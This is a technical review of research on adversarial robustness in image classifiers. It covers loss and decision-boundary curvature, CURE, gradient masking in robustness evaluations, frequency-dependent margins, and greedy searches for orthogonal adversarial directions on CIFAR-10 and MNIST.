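This one-dimensional answer is exact when the loss is steepest and most curved in the same direction. Replacing ‖g‖ with the gradient's component along the most curved direction gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 4, the shortest perturbation is between 0.50 and 0.61 long for a cosine of 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 long for a cosine of 0.90.

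Both bounds fall as the curvature rises, if nothing else changes. They also fall as the gradient gets larger, so a network with a linear loss can still be fragile. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the older view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although they contrast the two. A steep linear loss already puts the boundary close, and positive curvature brings it closer.

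### The Hessian before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then fine-tuned them on adversarial images generated by DeepFool. Starting from trained networks let them isolate the effect of the adversarial images. They computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 random test images and averaged them.

Because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, they estimated the curvature by comparing gradients a short distance h apart, using

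Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h.

The original networks had only a few large eigenvalues, and adversarial training greatly reduced them. It also changed how much an attacker gains from a more elaborate search. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255.

| Attack | Original network | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
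| DeepFool, l-infinity version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The original network's gradient changes so quickly that an attacker gains a lot by recomputing it after every step. After adversarial training, a one-step attack is almost as effective as a twenty-step attack.

### Training for low curvature directly

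Lower curvature could be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without minimising the loss on adversarial images. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the loss, where z is a unit vector made from the signs of the gradient. They chose this direction because the gradient tends to lie close to the most curved direction, and penalising every direction would take too long. CURE needs two gradient computations per step, compared with about ten for a strong attack in adversarial training.

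The table compares CIFAR-10 networks attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The figures for adversarial training come from an earlier paper by other researchers.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Natural | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
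| WideResNet | Natural | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described CURE in their abstract as "on par with adversarial training", but its accuracy under attack was 4 to 7 points lower. They suggested that adversarial training has higher-order effects that CURE misses, or that they had not found the best settings. The rise in accuracy under attack from zero to about 40% is still good evidence that low curvature helps make a network robust. It doesn't show that curvature is the whole mechanism, because CURE also lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 points, so it must have changed the networks in other ways.

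*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robustness on test images from declining late in training, a common problem. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper bound on a network's curvature over the whole input space and proposes penalising that bound during training.

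### A flat boundary with a curved loss

The Hessian spectra describe the curvature of the loss, which can be curved even where the decision boundary is flat. For example, if F = 10x₁, the boundary is the hyperplane x₁ = 0. With the two-class logarithmic loss, ln(1 + e^(−F)), the second derivative along x₁ is 10.5 at x₁ = 0.2. A linear approximation of the loss at that point puts the boundary 0.475 away, and a quadratic approximation puts it 0.234 away, while the true distance is 0.2. If F = x₁ instead, the boundary is the same, but the second derivative at that point is only 0.25.

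The loss can also be nearly flat when the decision boundary is curved. For example, F = 25 − x₁² − x₂² has a circular boundary, but the loss at the circle's centre is about 10⁻¹¹ and almost perfectly flat.

A drop in the eigenvalues therefore doesn't by itself show that the boundary has become flatter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues based that claim on cross-sections, in which the retrained networks' boundaries were farther from the image and less curved. Paiton and colleagues later measured principal curvatures on the boundary itself and also found that adversarial training flattens it.

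### Gradient masking

A loss can look flat even when the boundary is very close. If F = 1,000x₁, the loss at x₁ = 0.2 is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is also zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, even though the boundary is only 0.2 away. This is an extreme form of gradient masking, the effect that made GAAS miss nearby boundaries on ImageNet.

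In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any prediction, and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. They also combined four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, into a standard test called AutoAttack. They retested more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

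Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, but judged that adversarial training did not. They also listed five warning signs of masking, such as a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, or a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every kind of masking, so the absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is robust.

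CURE did well on such checks. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, with accuracy at 44.5%. Both results are expected if the gradients were informative, though a stronger attack could still exist.

The defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows how robust a network with masked gradients can appear. It classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. On CIFAR-10, it kept 62% accuracy under AutoAttack. Large perturbations optimised against it also resembled the target class, as they do for many robust networks.

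Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss in a plane through an image and found it full of spikes, which are likely to trap a search that follows the gradient. When they adapted their attacks to the defence, accuracy fell to 11% with the same limit on the perturbations. Most test images therefore had a boundary nearby that the standard test had missed. (Attacks can also go wrong in the other direction. The first version of this evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large.)

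The gap between measured and true robust accuracy can be even wider. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a randomised model with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on a sample of CIFAR-10 images, although its true robust accuracy was below 20%. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the decision boundary lies outside the attack's search radius.

### Boundary curvature from labels alone

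*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated the curvature of the boundary from predicted labels alone, so masked gradients cannot mislead the method. It starts with an image and a point on the boundary, and queries the network near that point to estimate the boundary's normal. The estimated normal and the line from the image to the point define a plane.

Sun then finds a second boundary point in the plane and considers all the circles that pass through both points. Each circle has a point closest to the image, and these points form a curve. Sun finds where the predicted label changes along this curve and uses the curvature of the corresponding circle as the estimate.

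Sun compared standard and robust networks using pairs of images, measuring the boundary between the first image's class and the second's. The table gives the average logarithm of the curvature at distances of 1 to 2 from the first image for CIFAR-10 and 30 to 40 for ImageNet. The robust accuracies come from a public benchmark and were measured under different attack limits for the two norms.

| Data set | Model | Robust accuracy | Log curvature |
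|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0% | −0.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, l2 | 66.44% | −1.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, l2 | 78.80% | −3.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, l2 | 83.68% | −3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, l-infinity | 54.92% | −1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, l-infinity | 57.14% | −1.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, l-infinity | 59.64% | −1.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust, l-infinity | 67.73% | −3.03 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0% | 3.24 |
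| ImageNet | Robust, l-infinity | 26.24% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet | Robust, l-infinity | 29.22% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | Robust, l-infinity | 34.96% | 0.17 |

Every robust model had a less curved boundary than the standard one, including at larger distances. Among the robust models, curvature decreases with robustness less consistently than Sun's discussion suggests. On CIFAR-10, for example, the most robust l2 model had a slightly more curved boundary than the second most robust.

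The individual numbers are rough. Sun measures lengths relative to the current distance from the image, so estimates at different distances are not directly comparable. The method also doesn't distinguish a boundary that bends towards the image from one that bends away. The estimated normal was typically off by 38 to 48 degrees within the plane, and Sun discarded curvatures above 1,000. In a separate check on the standard CIFAR-10 network, again at distances of 1 to 2, the average log curvature was between 1.49 and 1.79 instead of −0.63. Sun doesn't explain this difference, which is about as large as many of the gaps between standard and robust models.

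The overall direction still agrees with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' cross-sections and Paiton and colleagues' measurements. Sun also found that high curvature doesn't always make an attack easier. Most attacks progressed faster when they could aim for any wrong class than when they had to reach one chosen class, even though the boundary was less curved in the first case.

### Margins along spatial frequencies

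In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured in which directions the boundary has moved, which curvature doesn't show. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). They grouped neighbouring frequencies into small subspaces and used DeepFool to find the margin in each, which is the length of the shortest successful perturbation within that subspace.

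An artificial data set with 100 dimensions shows that random subspaces would have hidden the pattern. Its two classes differed along one direction, and the other directions were noise. A trained network had a median margin of 2.5 along the useful direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it. In an unrestricted random three-dimensional subspace, the margin was only 27.9, because such a subspace nearly always has a small component along the useful direction.

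For naturally trained networks on MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were more even across frequencies. To see whether the data or the network caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins roughly swapped too. Different convolutional architectures trained on the same data also had similar margins. These results are good evidence that the data largely determine which directions are sensitive, at least for convolutional networks.

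They next trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It developed large margins at those frequencies and still classified 89.67% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.03% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network, which had learned to use the high frequencies, classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly.

In another experiment, they trained a network on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10, one with only low frequencies and one with only high frequencies, then removed the high-frequency copy and later restored it.

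| Stage of training | Accuracy, low-frequency images | Accuracy, high-frequency images |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| Low frequencies only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| Both copies again | 86.1% | 59.11% |

Without the second copy, the margins at high frequencies became very large and accuracy on those images fell to chance. Restoring the images largely reversed both changes. The network lost the boundary even though the boundary had not reduced accuracy on the remaining images, which suggests that a boundary lasts only while the training data support it.

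However, a network doesn't necessarily form a decision boundary along every useful feature in the data. A network trained on MNIST with the low frequencies removed reached 98.71% accuracy, so the high frequencies contain plenty of information about the digits, but networks trained on ordinary MNIST images mostly don't use it.

Adversarial training increased the margins on all three data sets, most of all at high frequencies. This is surprising because, on CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training had hardly any high-frequency content. On ImageNet, the naturally trained network's margins at high frequencies were already much larger than the training perturbations. Adversarial training therefore does more than push the boundary out along the directions of the attack.

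A second artificial data set shows how this could happen. The two classes were separated by a small gap in one direction and alternated in widely spaced bands in another. When the parameter controlling the gap's size was below 0.2, the network relied almost entirely on the bands. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to using only the gap. Moving the training points slightly in one direction thus removed the boundary in a perpendicular direction, while test accuracy stayed at 100%. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argued that adversarial training likewise keeps the network from using some features, although they left open whether other mechanisms contribute.

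Training on even a few adversarially perturbed images can reshape the decision boundary locally. In one experiment, researchers replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with their DeepFool versions, kept the correct labels, and continued training a ResNet-18. The boundary near those 100 images moved much farther away in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed far less near 1,000 unmodified training images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

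## Nearest-boundary subspaces measured in 2026

In November 2026, Paiton and colleagues published a study that measures both the distance to the decision boundary and the boundary's curvature. An earlier draft dates from 2021. They searched around each image for 50 nearby boundary points in mutually orthogonal directions and computed the principal curvatures at some of those points. By comparison, the frequency experiments measure the distance to the boundary within chosen subspaces, and the Hessian spectra describe the loss rather than the boundary.

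### The greedy search

The search starts from a correctly classified image x and finds η₁, the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. It then finds η₂, the shortest perturbation at right angles to η₁ that also changes the prediction, then η₃ at right angles to both, and so on. All pixel values of every x + ηₖ must be between 0 and 1, so no clipping is needed.

In a two-dimensional example, the class region is a disc of radius 5 around the origin, and the image lies at (4, 0). The shortest perturbation to the boundary, η₁, is (1, 0). The only perpendicular directions are straight up and down, and both reach the circle after a distance of 3, so η₂ is (0, 3) or (0, −3). If the boundary were the vertical line x₁ = 5 instead, η₁ would be the same, but no η₂ would exist.

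Paiton and colleagues ran the search on CIFAR-10 for two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each architecture, they used one naturally trained network and one adversarially trained with perturbations of size 0.5. They chose 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly, and stopped each search once it had found 50 directions. The search reached this limit for every image, so the experiment did not measure the maximum number of directions.

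### Distances before and after adversarial training

For the first ten directions, Paiton and colleagues report accuracy at several perturbation lengths. They multiply the network's ordinary test accuracy (95.25% for the naturally trained network and 90.83% for the adversarially trained one) by the share of the 100 images that keep their label. Dividing the reported accuracy by the ordinary accuracy therefore gives the number of images that keep their label. The table counts the images whose first, second or tenth perturbation is no longer than the stated length.

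| Length | Natural, 1st | Natural, 2nd | Natural, 10th | Adversarial, 1st | Adversarial, 2nd | Adversarial, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

For 89 of the 100 images, the naturally trained network has at least ten orthogonal adversarial directions of length 0.25 or less. A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by just over one brightness level out of 255.

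After adversarial training, the boundary is much farther away. The median length of the first perturbation rises from slightly above 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1, and that of the tenth rises from between 0.1 and 0.25 to between 1 and 2. Still, 28 images have a boundary within 0.5, the size of the perturbations used in training. Only the curvatures decrease, although the abstract says the study measures how much both boundary distances and curvatures "reduce" after adversarial training.

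Each search must satisfy all the earlier restrictions and one more, so successive perturbations cannot get shorter if the search is exact. The method therefore explains why the lengths rise, and only how slowly they rise is a finding about the network. On the naturally trained network, 98 images have a perturbation of length 0.25 or less in the first direction, and 89 still do in the tenth.

The two naturally trained architectures had similar distances to the boundary. Among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had a more distant boundary than the ResNet, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between natural and adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues concluded that the training method affects the boundary far more than the architecture does. They tested only two architectures, both convolutional networks with skip connections. In Somepalli and colleagues' planes, the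 class regions of fully connected networks and transformers differed most from those of convolutional networks. Paiton and colleagues call their adversarially trained WideResNet the state of the art for CIFAR-10, but it dates from 2020.

The longer perturbations for the adversarially trained network sometimes resemble the new class. Some that change the label from ship to car add shapes that look like wheels. One ship with a perturbation of length 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, but a horse with a longer perturbation, of length 1.2, is still clearly a horse. So no single length marks the point where a change of label becomes reasonable.

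### How many directions a flat classifier allows

A flat model gives a limit for the greedy count. It assumes that all ten class scores are linear functions of the input, so each of the nine rival classes has its own flat boundary with the correct class. It also assumes that the search always finds the shortest perturbation and that pixel values are unbounded.

The first perturbation, η₁, is then perpendicular to the nearest rival's boundary. Every later perturbation is perpendicular to η₁, so it runs parallel to that boundary and cannot reach it. The second perturbation, η₂, must therefore reach a different rival. It points along the part of that rival's normal that is perpendicular to η₁, so the normal lies in the span of η₁ and η₂, and later perturbations cannot reach this rival either. Each step rules out at least one rival, so the search stops after at most nine directions, however many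 dimensions the input has.

For example, let the image be at the origin in three dimensions, and let the correct class tie with one rival class where x₁ = 1 and with another where x₁ + x₂ = 2. The first perturbation is (1, 0, 0). The shortest step to the second boundary has length √2 but is not orthogonal to the first perturbation, so the search has to take (0, 2, 0). The only direction left is the third axis, and moving along it does not change either rival's score relative to the correct class.

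An exact search on a flat ten-class model without pixel limits therefore could not have produced the 50 directions found on CIFAR-10. Paiton and colleagues do not make this argument. Pixel limits can add directions, because the shortest perturbation that stays within them may not be perpendicular to the boundary. They are unlikely to add many on the naturally trained network, where the perturbations change a typical pixel value by about one brightness level or less. The remaining explanations are that the boundary curves or that the search missed the shortest perturbations.

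The boundary would have to curve sharply relative to its distance from the image. If a boundary at distance r curves around the image with radius R, a step perpendicular to the shortest direction reaches it at a distance of √(2Rr − r²). For that distance to be 2.5r, R must be about 3.6r, or 0.36 when r = 0.1.

A search error can have the same effect as curvature. Suppose that there is one flat boundary at distance r, and that the search returns orthogonal perturbations of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on. The cosine of each with the boundary's normal is r/Lᵢ, and the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1:

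(r/L₁)² + (r/L₂)² + … ≤ 1.

An exact search finds a first perturbation of length L₁ = r, which accounts for the whole sum. If the first perturbation is 8% too long, a second about 2.5 times as long can also fit. For nine perturbations, each 2.5 times as long as the first, to fit alongside it, the first must be 56% too long, which is a large error for a good search.

The test is less decisive when there are several rival classes. With nine rivals and 50 orthogonal directions, at least six directions must lead to the same rival, so the longest of those six is at least √6, or about 2.4, times the true boundary distance. Nothing else in the flat model requires the lengths to be large. A poor search on a flat ten-class model could therefore return 50 orthogonal perturbations of similar lengths. All 50 would then be much longer than the true shortest perturbation, which a stronger attack could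 check.

The count of 50 is not comparable with the subspace of about 25 dimensions that Tramèr and colleagues reported. When there is one flat boundary, the GAAS count grows with the square of the perturbation budget, while an exact greedy search finds one direction at any budget.

### Directions between the axes

A set of 50 short perturbations gives the distance to the boundary only along those 50 directions. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured the distance along random directions drawn from the span of the first few perturbations, then from the spans of progressively larger sets. On CIFAR-10, the average distance and the variation between directions both rose slowly and smoothly with the number of dimensions.

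For comparison, suppose the only nearby boundary is flat and perpendicular to η₁. In a 50-dimensional span, half of all random directions lead away from it, and half of the rest reach it only after a step more than ten times as long as η₁. A slowly growing average distance is inconsistent with this picture but fits a boundary that lies close in many directions within the span.

In one of their checks, on a single image, the boundary was almost equally close in nearly every sampled direction. They drew 100 directions from the image's 50-dimensional span on the naturally trained network, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The mean distance was 0.0933, and the standard deviation of the means across seeds was only 0.0007. Averages of 100 samples vary about a tenth as much as single samples, so the distances in individual directions had a standard deviation of roughly 0.007, or 8% of the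 mean.

That image was probably unusual. In a second check, on 100 images, the running average still changed by about 0.004 on average as the sample approached 100 directions. Changes of that size imply a typical spread in distance of about 0.5 if each step added one direction, or about 0.2 if each step added five. Both figures exceed the boundary distance of most images on this network, so some directions must have led much farther before reaching a boundary.

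Paiton and colleagues also drew cross-sections in planes that contain one of the axes and the farthest boundary point in their sample. In most of these planes, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly from the axis to that point. In a smaller number, the boundary lay much farther away between the axes than along them.

Some of these boundary points are not valid images, because their pixel values fall below 0 or above 1. Each ηₖ leads to a valid image, and so does any weighted average of the ηₖ, because the set of valid images is convex. But a random direction may subtract one perturbation from another or combine several into a longer step, and either can push pixel values out of range. The network still assigns these points a class, so they help describe the boundary, but an attacker could not use them.

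### Weaker results on MNIST

This problem was severe on MNIST, where Paiton and colleagues repeated the study with 500 images. In the six-dimensional spans of the naturally trained network, 90% of the random directions met the boundary outside the valid pixel range. Most of the adversarial images lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of that range. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

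Much of the difficulty comes from black pixels. A valid perturbation can only brighten a black pixel or leave it unchanged, so subtracting a perturbation that brightens one gives an invalid image. This limit also makes orthogonal perturbations harder to find. Two perturbations are orthogonal if the products of their changes at each pixel sum to zero, and at black pixels these products are never negative. The two perturbations must therefore either brighten different black pixels or offset the overlap by changing other pixels in opposite directions.

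The boundary was also farther away than on CIFAR-10. The first perturbation had a length of at most 2 for 98% of the images on the naturally trained network and 30% on the adversarially trained one. The fifth had a length of at most 4 for 85% and 33%, respectively.

The MNIST figures for later directions are less reliable. At length 4, the accuracy of the naturally trained network falls from 37.46% for the ninth direction to 32.74% for the tenth, and that of the adversarially trained network falls from 85.42% to 80.16%. An exact search on a fixed set of images could not produce these drops, because each image's tenth perturbation would be at least as long as its ninth. One likely reason is that the set of images changed, since an image for which the search found only nine directions can contribute to the ninth figure but not to the tenth. The remaining images would be those with the most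 accessible boundaries, which would make the later distances look shorter. Missed minima could produce the same pattern.

Random variation between training runs was a smaller problem. Paiton and colleagues trained each kind of MNIST network with five seeds, and the distances varied less between seeds for a single image than between images for a single seed. They used this result to justify training each CIFAR-10 network with only one seed.

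### The curvature of a level set

The decision boundary between two classes is the level set F = 0 of the logit difference. To find its curvature at a boundary point p, follow a path γ(s) that stays on the boundary, starts at p and moves at unit speed in a direction v. Since F is zero all along the path, its derivatives along the path are zero too. The first derivative gives ∇F·v = 0, so v is perpendicular to the gradient. The second gives

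vᵀHv + ∇F·γ″ = 0,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The acceleration γ″ describes how the path bends, and its component along the unit normal N = ∇F/‖∇F‖ is the part of the bending that the surface forces on it. The curvature in direction v is therefore

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of −H/‖∇F‖, with H restricted to the n − 1 directions tangent to the boundary. The minus sign depends on which way the normal points.

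The formula can be checked on a sphere. If F(x) = x·x, the gradient of F has length 2r on the sphere of radius r, and H is twice the identity matrix. Apart from the sign, the formula gives 2/(2r) = 1/r in every tangent direction, which is the curvature of the sphere.

Paiton and colleagues used this test to compare their own method with earlier formulas, and concluded that the earlier ones were wrong. One of these, which Poole and colleagues published in 2016, computes the eigenvalues of

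PHP/‖∇F‖, with P = I − NNᵀ.

The matrix P removes a vector's component along the normal and leaves tangent vectors unchanged. The formula therefore gives the same n − 1 tangential curvatures as above, up to sign, plus a zero eigenvalue for the normal direction.

That extra zero accounts for the whole reported error. On a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, the other n − 1 eigenvalues are exactly 1/r. Paiton and colleagues compared all n eigenvalues with 1/r, so the zero adds an error of 1/r, and the average error is 1/(nr). This matches the errors they report for all nine combinations of dimension and radius in their test. In ten dimensions with a radius of 0.1, for example, the formula gives nine curvatures of 10 and one zero, so the average error is 1.0, as they report. Their paper does not include this check. The tangential curvatures are correct, and one can discard the zero. For an image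 with 3,072 values, keeping it would change the mean curvature by only about 0.03%.

They also derive the tangential formula before continuing to another expression, which describes the boundary as the graph of a function g that gives one coordinate in terms of the others. If the chosen coordinate axis points along the gradient, the slopes of g are zero at p, and their formula reduces to the tangential second derivatives of F divided by ‖∇F‖, so the two methods are identical in that case.

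The second formula Paiton and colleagues criticised does fail. It comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, and they quote it with P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which uses the gradient itself instead of the unit normal. This P removes the normal component only if the gradient has length 1. Otherwise it shrinks or stretches that component, and on most surfaces the remainder also distorts the tangential curvatures. Doubling F leaves the boundary where it is but changes the formula's answer by more than a constant factor. However, the errors they report don't quite fit their description of the test. For a unit circle and F(x) = x·x, the average error should be 4, but they report 24. It is unclear whether the published curvature measurements used this version, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers may have computed the right values for their own cases.

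Their printed formula for the second derivatives of g has the wrong index on one mixed derivative. Testing on the sphere could not reveal the same error in their code, because the mixed second derivatives of x·x are all zero. A tilted ellipsoid would be a stricter test. The error has no effect if the chosen axis points along the gradient, because the mixed derivative is then multiplied by a slope of zero.

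The earlier measurements of boundary curvature are therefore more reliable than the paper suggests, as long as they used a normalised projection. They also weaken the paper's claim to be the first comprehensive measurement of boundary curvature in nonlinear networks, since Fawzi and colleagues had already measured principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### Which way the nearby boundary bends

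For the curvature measurements, Paiton and colleagues trained networks with the ELU activation, which replaces the sharp corner of ReLU with a smooth exponential curve. ELU has a second derivative everywhere except where its input is zero, where the second derivative jumps from 1 to 0. Paiton and colleagues describe it simply as twice differentiable, and the exception still allows curvatures to be computed at almost all boundary points. Using ELU instead of ReLU had little effect on accuracy.

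They used 50 of the CIFAR-10 images, with ten directions each, for ResNet-50, and only ten images with eight directions each for the more expensive WideResNet. At every boundary point, some principal curvatures were positive and others negative. Four comparisons stand out:

- The boundary had higher mean curvature between an image and its adversarial versions than between two ordinary test images.
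- Its curvature was notably larger within the spans of the greedy directions than within random subspaces.
- Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, and more so close to the images.
- The difference between natural and adversarial training was smaller in random subspaces than in the greedy ones.

The contrast between greedy and random subspaces supports the idea that the boundary is flat on average but bends sharply in a few directions, which the square-root law had not ruled out.

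The flattening agrees with the cross-sections of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and because it is measured on the boundary itself, it does not depend on the shape of the loss. But curvature also falls when a boundary is simply scaled up. Enlarging a boundary sevenfold, with the image fixed at the centre, makes every curvature seven times smaller. Adversarial training moved the boundary about five to ten times farther away, so its curvature would fall somewhat even if its shape stayed the same. To show that the boundary is also flatter relative to its distance, one would have to compare the product of curvature and distance for each image, but Paiton and colleagues report the two separately.

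The sign of the curvature is clearer than in earlier work. Positive curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image, and negative curvature means that it bulges towards the image. Curvature at the nearest boundary point can be positive only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image. Near images, the boundaries of naturally trained networks tended to have negative mean curvature, both in the full input space and within the greedy subspaces. This agrees with the noise experiments of He and colleagues, which also suggested a bulge towards the natural image.

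A boundary that bulges towards the image is harder to reconcile with the number of greedy directions, because it curves away on either side of the nearest point, so steps at right angles to η₁ do not meet that part of it. Curvature can supply a second direction nearby only if the boundary wraps around the image along that direction. This is possible even when the mean curvature is negative, since a few directions can still have strongly positive curvature. The other directions might also lead to different rival classes, or to parts of the same boundary that bend back farther away, or the search might have missed the true minima. To separate these explanations, one could measure the curvature at the first boundary point along each later direction and check whether it predicts the length of the later perturbation.

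### Which classes lie nearby

Other rival classes can account for only some of the 50 directions. Paiton and colleagues recorded the class on the far side of each boundary point and, for each original class, calculated the entropy of the recorded classes. Entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same rival and highest if the directions lead to all nine rivals equally often.

For ResNet-50, the entropy averaged over the ten original classes was 1.52 with natural training and 1.70 with adversarial training. If the entropies use natural logarithms, they are equivalent to about 4.6 and 5.5 equally common rival classes. A typical rival would then account for roughly ten of the 50 directions, whereas an exact search on a flat classifier would find only one direction per rival.

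Paiton and colleagues concluded that adversarial training brings a more even mixture of classes close to the images, but the results for individual classes are less consistent. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes with ResNet-50 but for only six with WideResNet, where the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 with ResNet-50 and fell from 1.53 to 1.41 with WideResNet. Each class had only ten images, and each kind of network was trained only once, so chance could explain differences of this size.

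### Isolated pockets and sharp protrusions

Paiton and colleagues argue that their results refute two explanations of adversarial examples. One, suggested by Szegedy and colleagues, is that adversarial inputs lie in isolated pockets. The other, which Paiton and colleagues attribute to a 2019 paper by Yu and colleagues, is that the boundary has sharp protrusions towards the images.

On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the boundary stayed small as the span of the perturbations grew, which is good evidence against small, scattered pockets. If each of the 50 perturbations ended in a separate tiny pocket, most random directions between them would miss the pockets and continue far into the original class. An imperfect search does not weaken this evidence, because every perturbation it found changes the prediction and a better search could only find a closer boundary.

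The experiment locates only the near side of the misclassified region. A direction may cross a thin layer of another class and return to the original class, and the distance to the first crossing would be the same as for a thick region. Following each direction past the boundary would measure the region's thickness. The experiment also does not show that neighbouring directions enter the same region, since many of them lead to different classes.

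The sample also covers only 50 of 3,072 dimensions, or 1.6%, and the search selected them because the boundary was close. A step in a random direction through the whole input space has only about 13% of its length within a given 50-dimensional subspace. Szegedy and colleagues also suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable. Random noise can still be extremely unlikely to produce such inputs, even if they fill broad regions of the chosen subspace.

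The measurements are evidence against a narrow spike in the boundary but are compatible with a broad bulge. A narrow spike would come close to the image in one direction and recede quickly in the others, which does not fit ten orthogonal directions of length 0.25 or less. However, the negative mean curvature means that the boundary tends to bulge towards the image. The measurements establish this only for smooth ELU networks, because a ReLU network's boundary bends only at the creases between its facets, where the second derivatives used to measure curvature do not exist. Paiton and colleagues list networks with such activations among the cases for future work.

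## The size of whole class regions

The greedy search of Paiton and colleagues covered 50 of the 3,072 dimensions around each photograph. Two other studies estimated the dimension of whole class regions. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) searched random slices of input space for images that a network confidently assigns to a chosen class. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, argued that the high dimension of these regions causes adversarial examples.

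### When a random slice meets its target

An affine subspace is a flat slice that need not pass through the origin, like a line or a plane placed anywhere in a room. One can reach every point of an m-dimensional slice from a starting point by choosing m numbers, one for each direction in the slice. If the target is a k-dimensional affine subspace of a d-dimensional space, it consists of the solutions to d − k independent linear equations. Finding a point in both means solving those d − k equations with m unknowns. For a random slice, a solution exists if there are at least as many unknowns as equations, so the two meet if

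m + k ≥ d.

In three dimensions, let the target be the plane x₃ = 0 and the slice be the line (1, 2, 3) + t(1, 0, −1). The third coordinate is zero at t = 3, so the slice meets the target at (4, 2, 0). Now let the target be the third axis, where x₁ and x₂ are both zero. The line (1, 2, 3) + t(1, 1, 1) misses it because x₁ is zero at t = −1 but x₂ is zero at t = −2. A random plane has two free parameters, so it would hit the axis at one point.

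The rule also gives a lower bound on the dimension of an unknown target. If random 30-dimensional slices of a 3,072-dimensional space reliably hit an affine target, the target must have at least 3,042 dimensions.

### Searching for confident inputs

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension* (2018) had studied training by restricting a network's weights to a random subspace and gradually enlarging it. Fort and colleagues applied the same idea to inputs. Their target was the set of images that the network assigns to a given class with a probability above some threshold, usually 50%.

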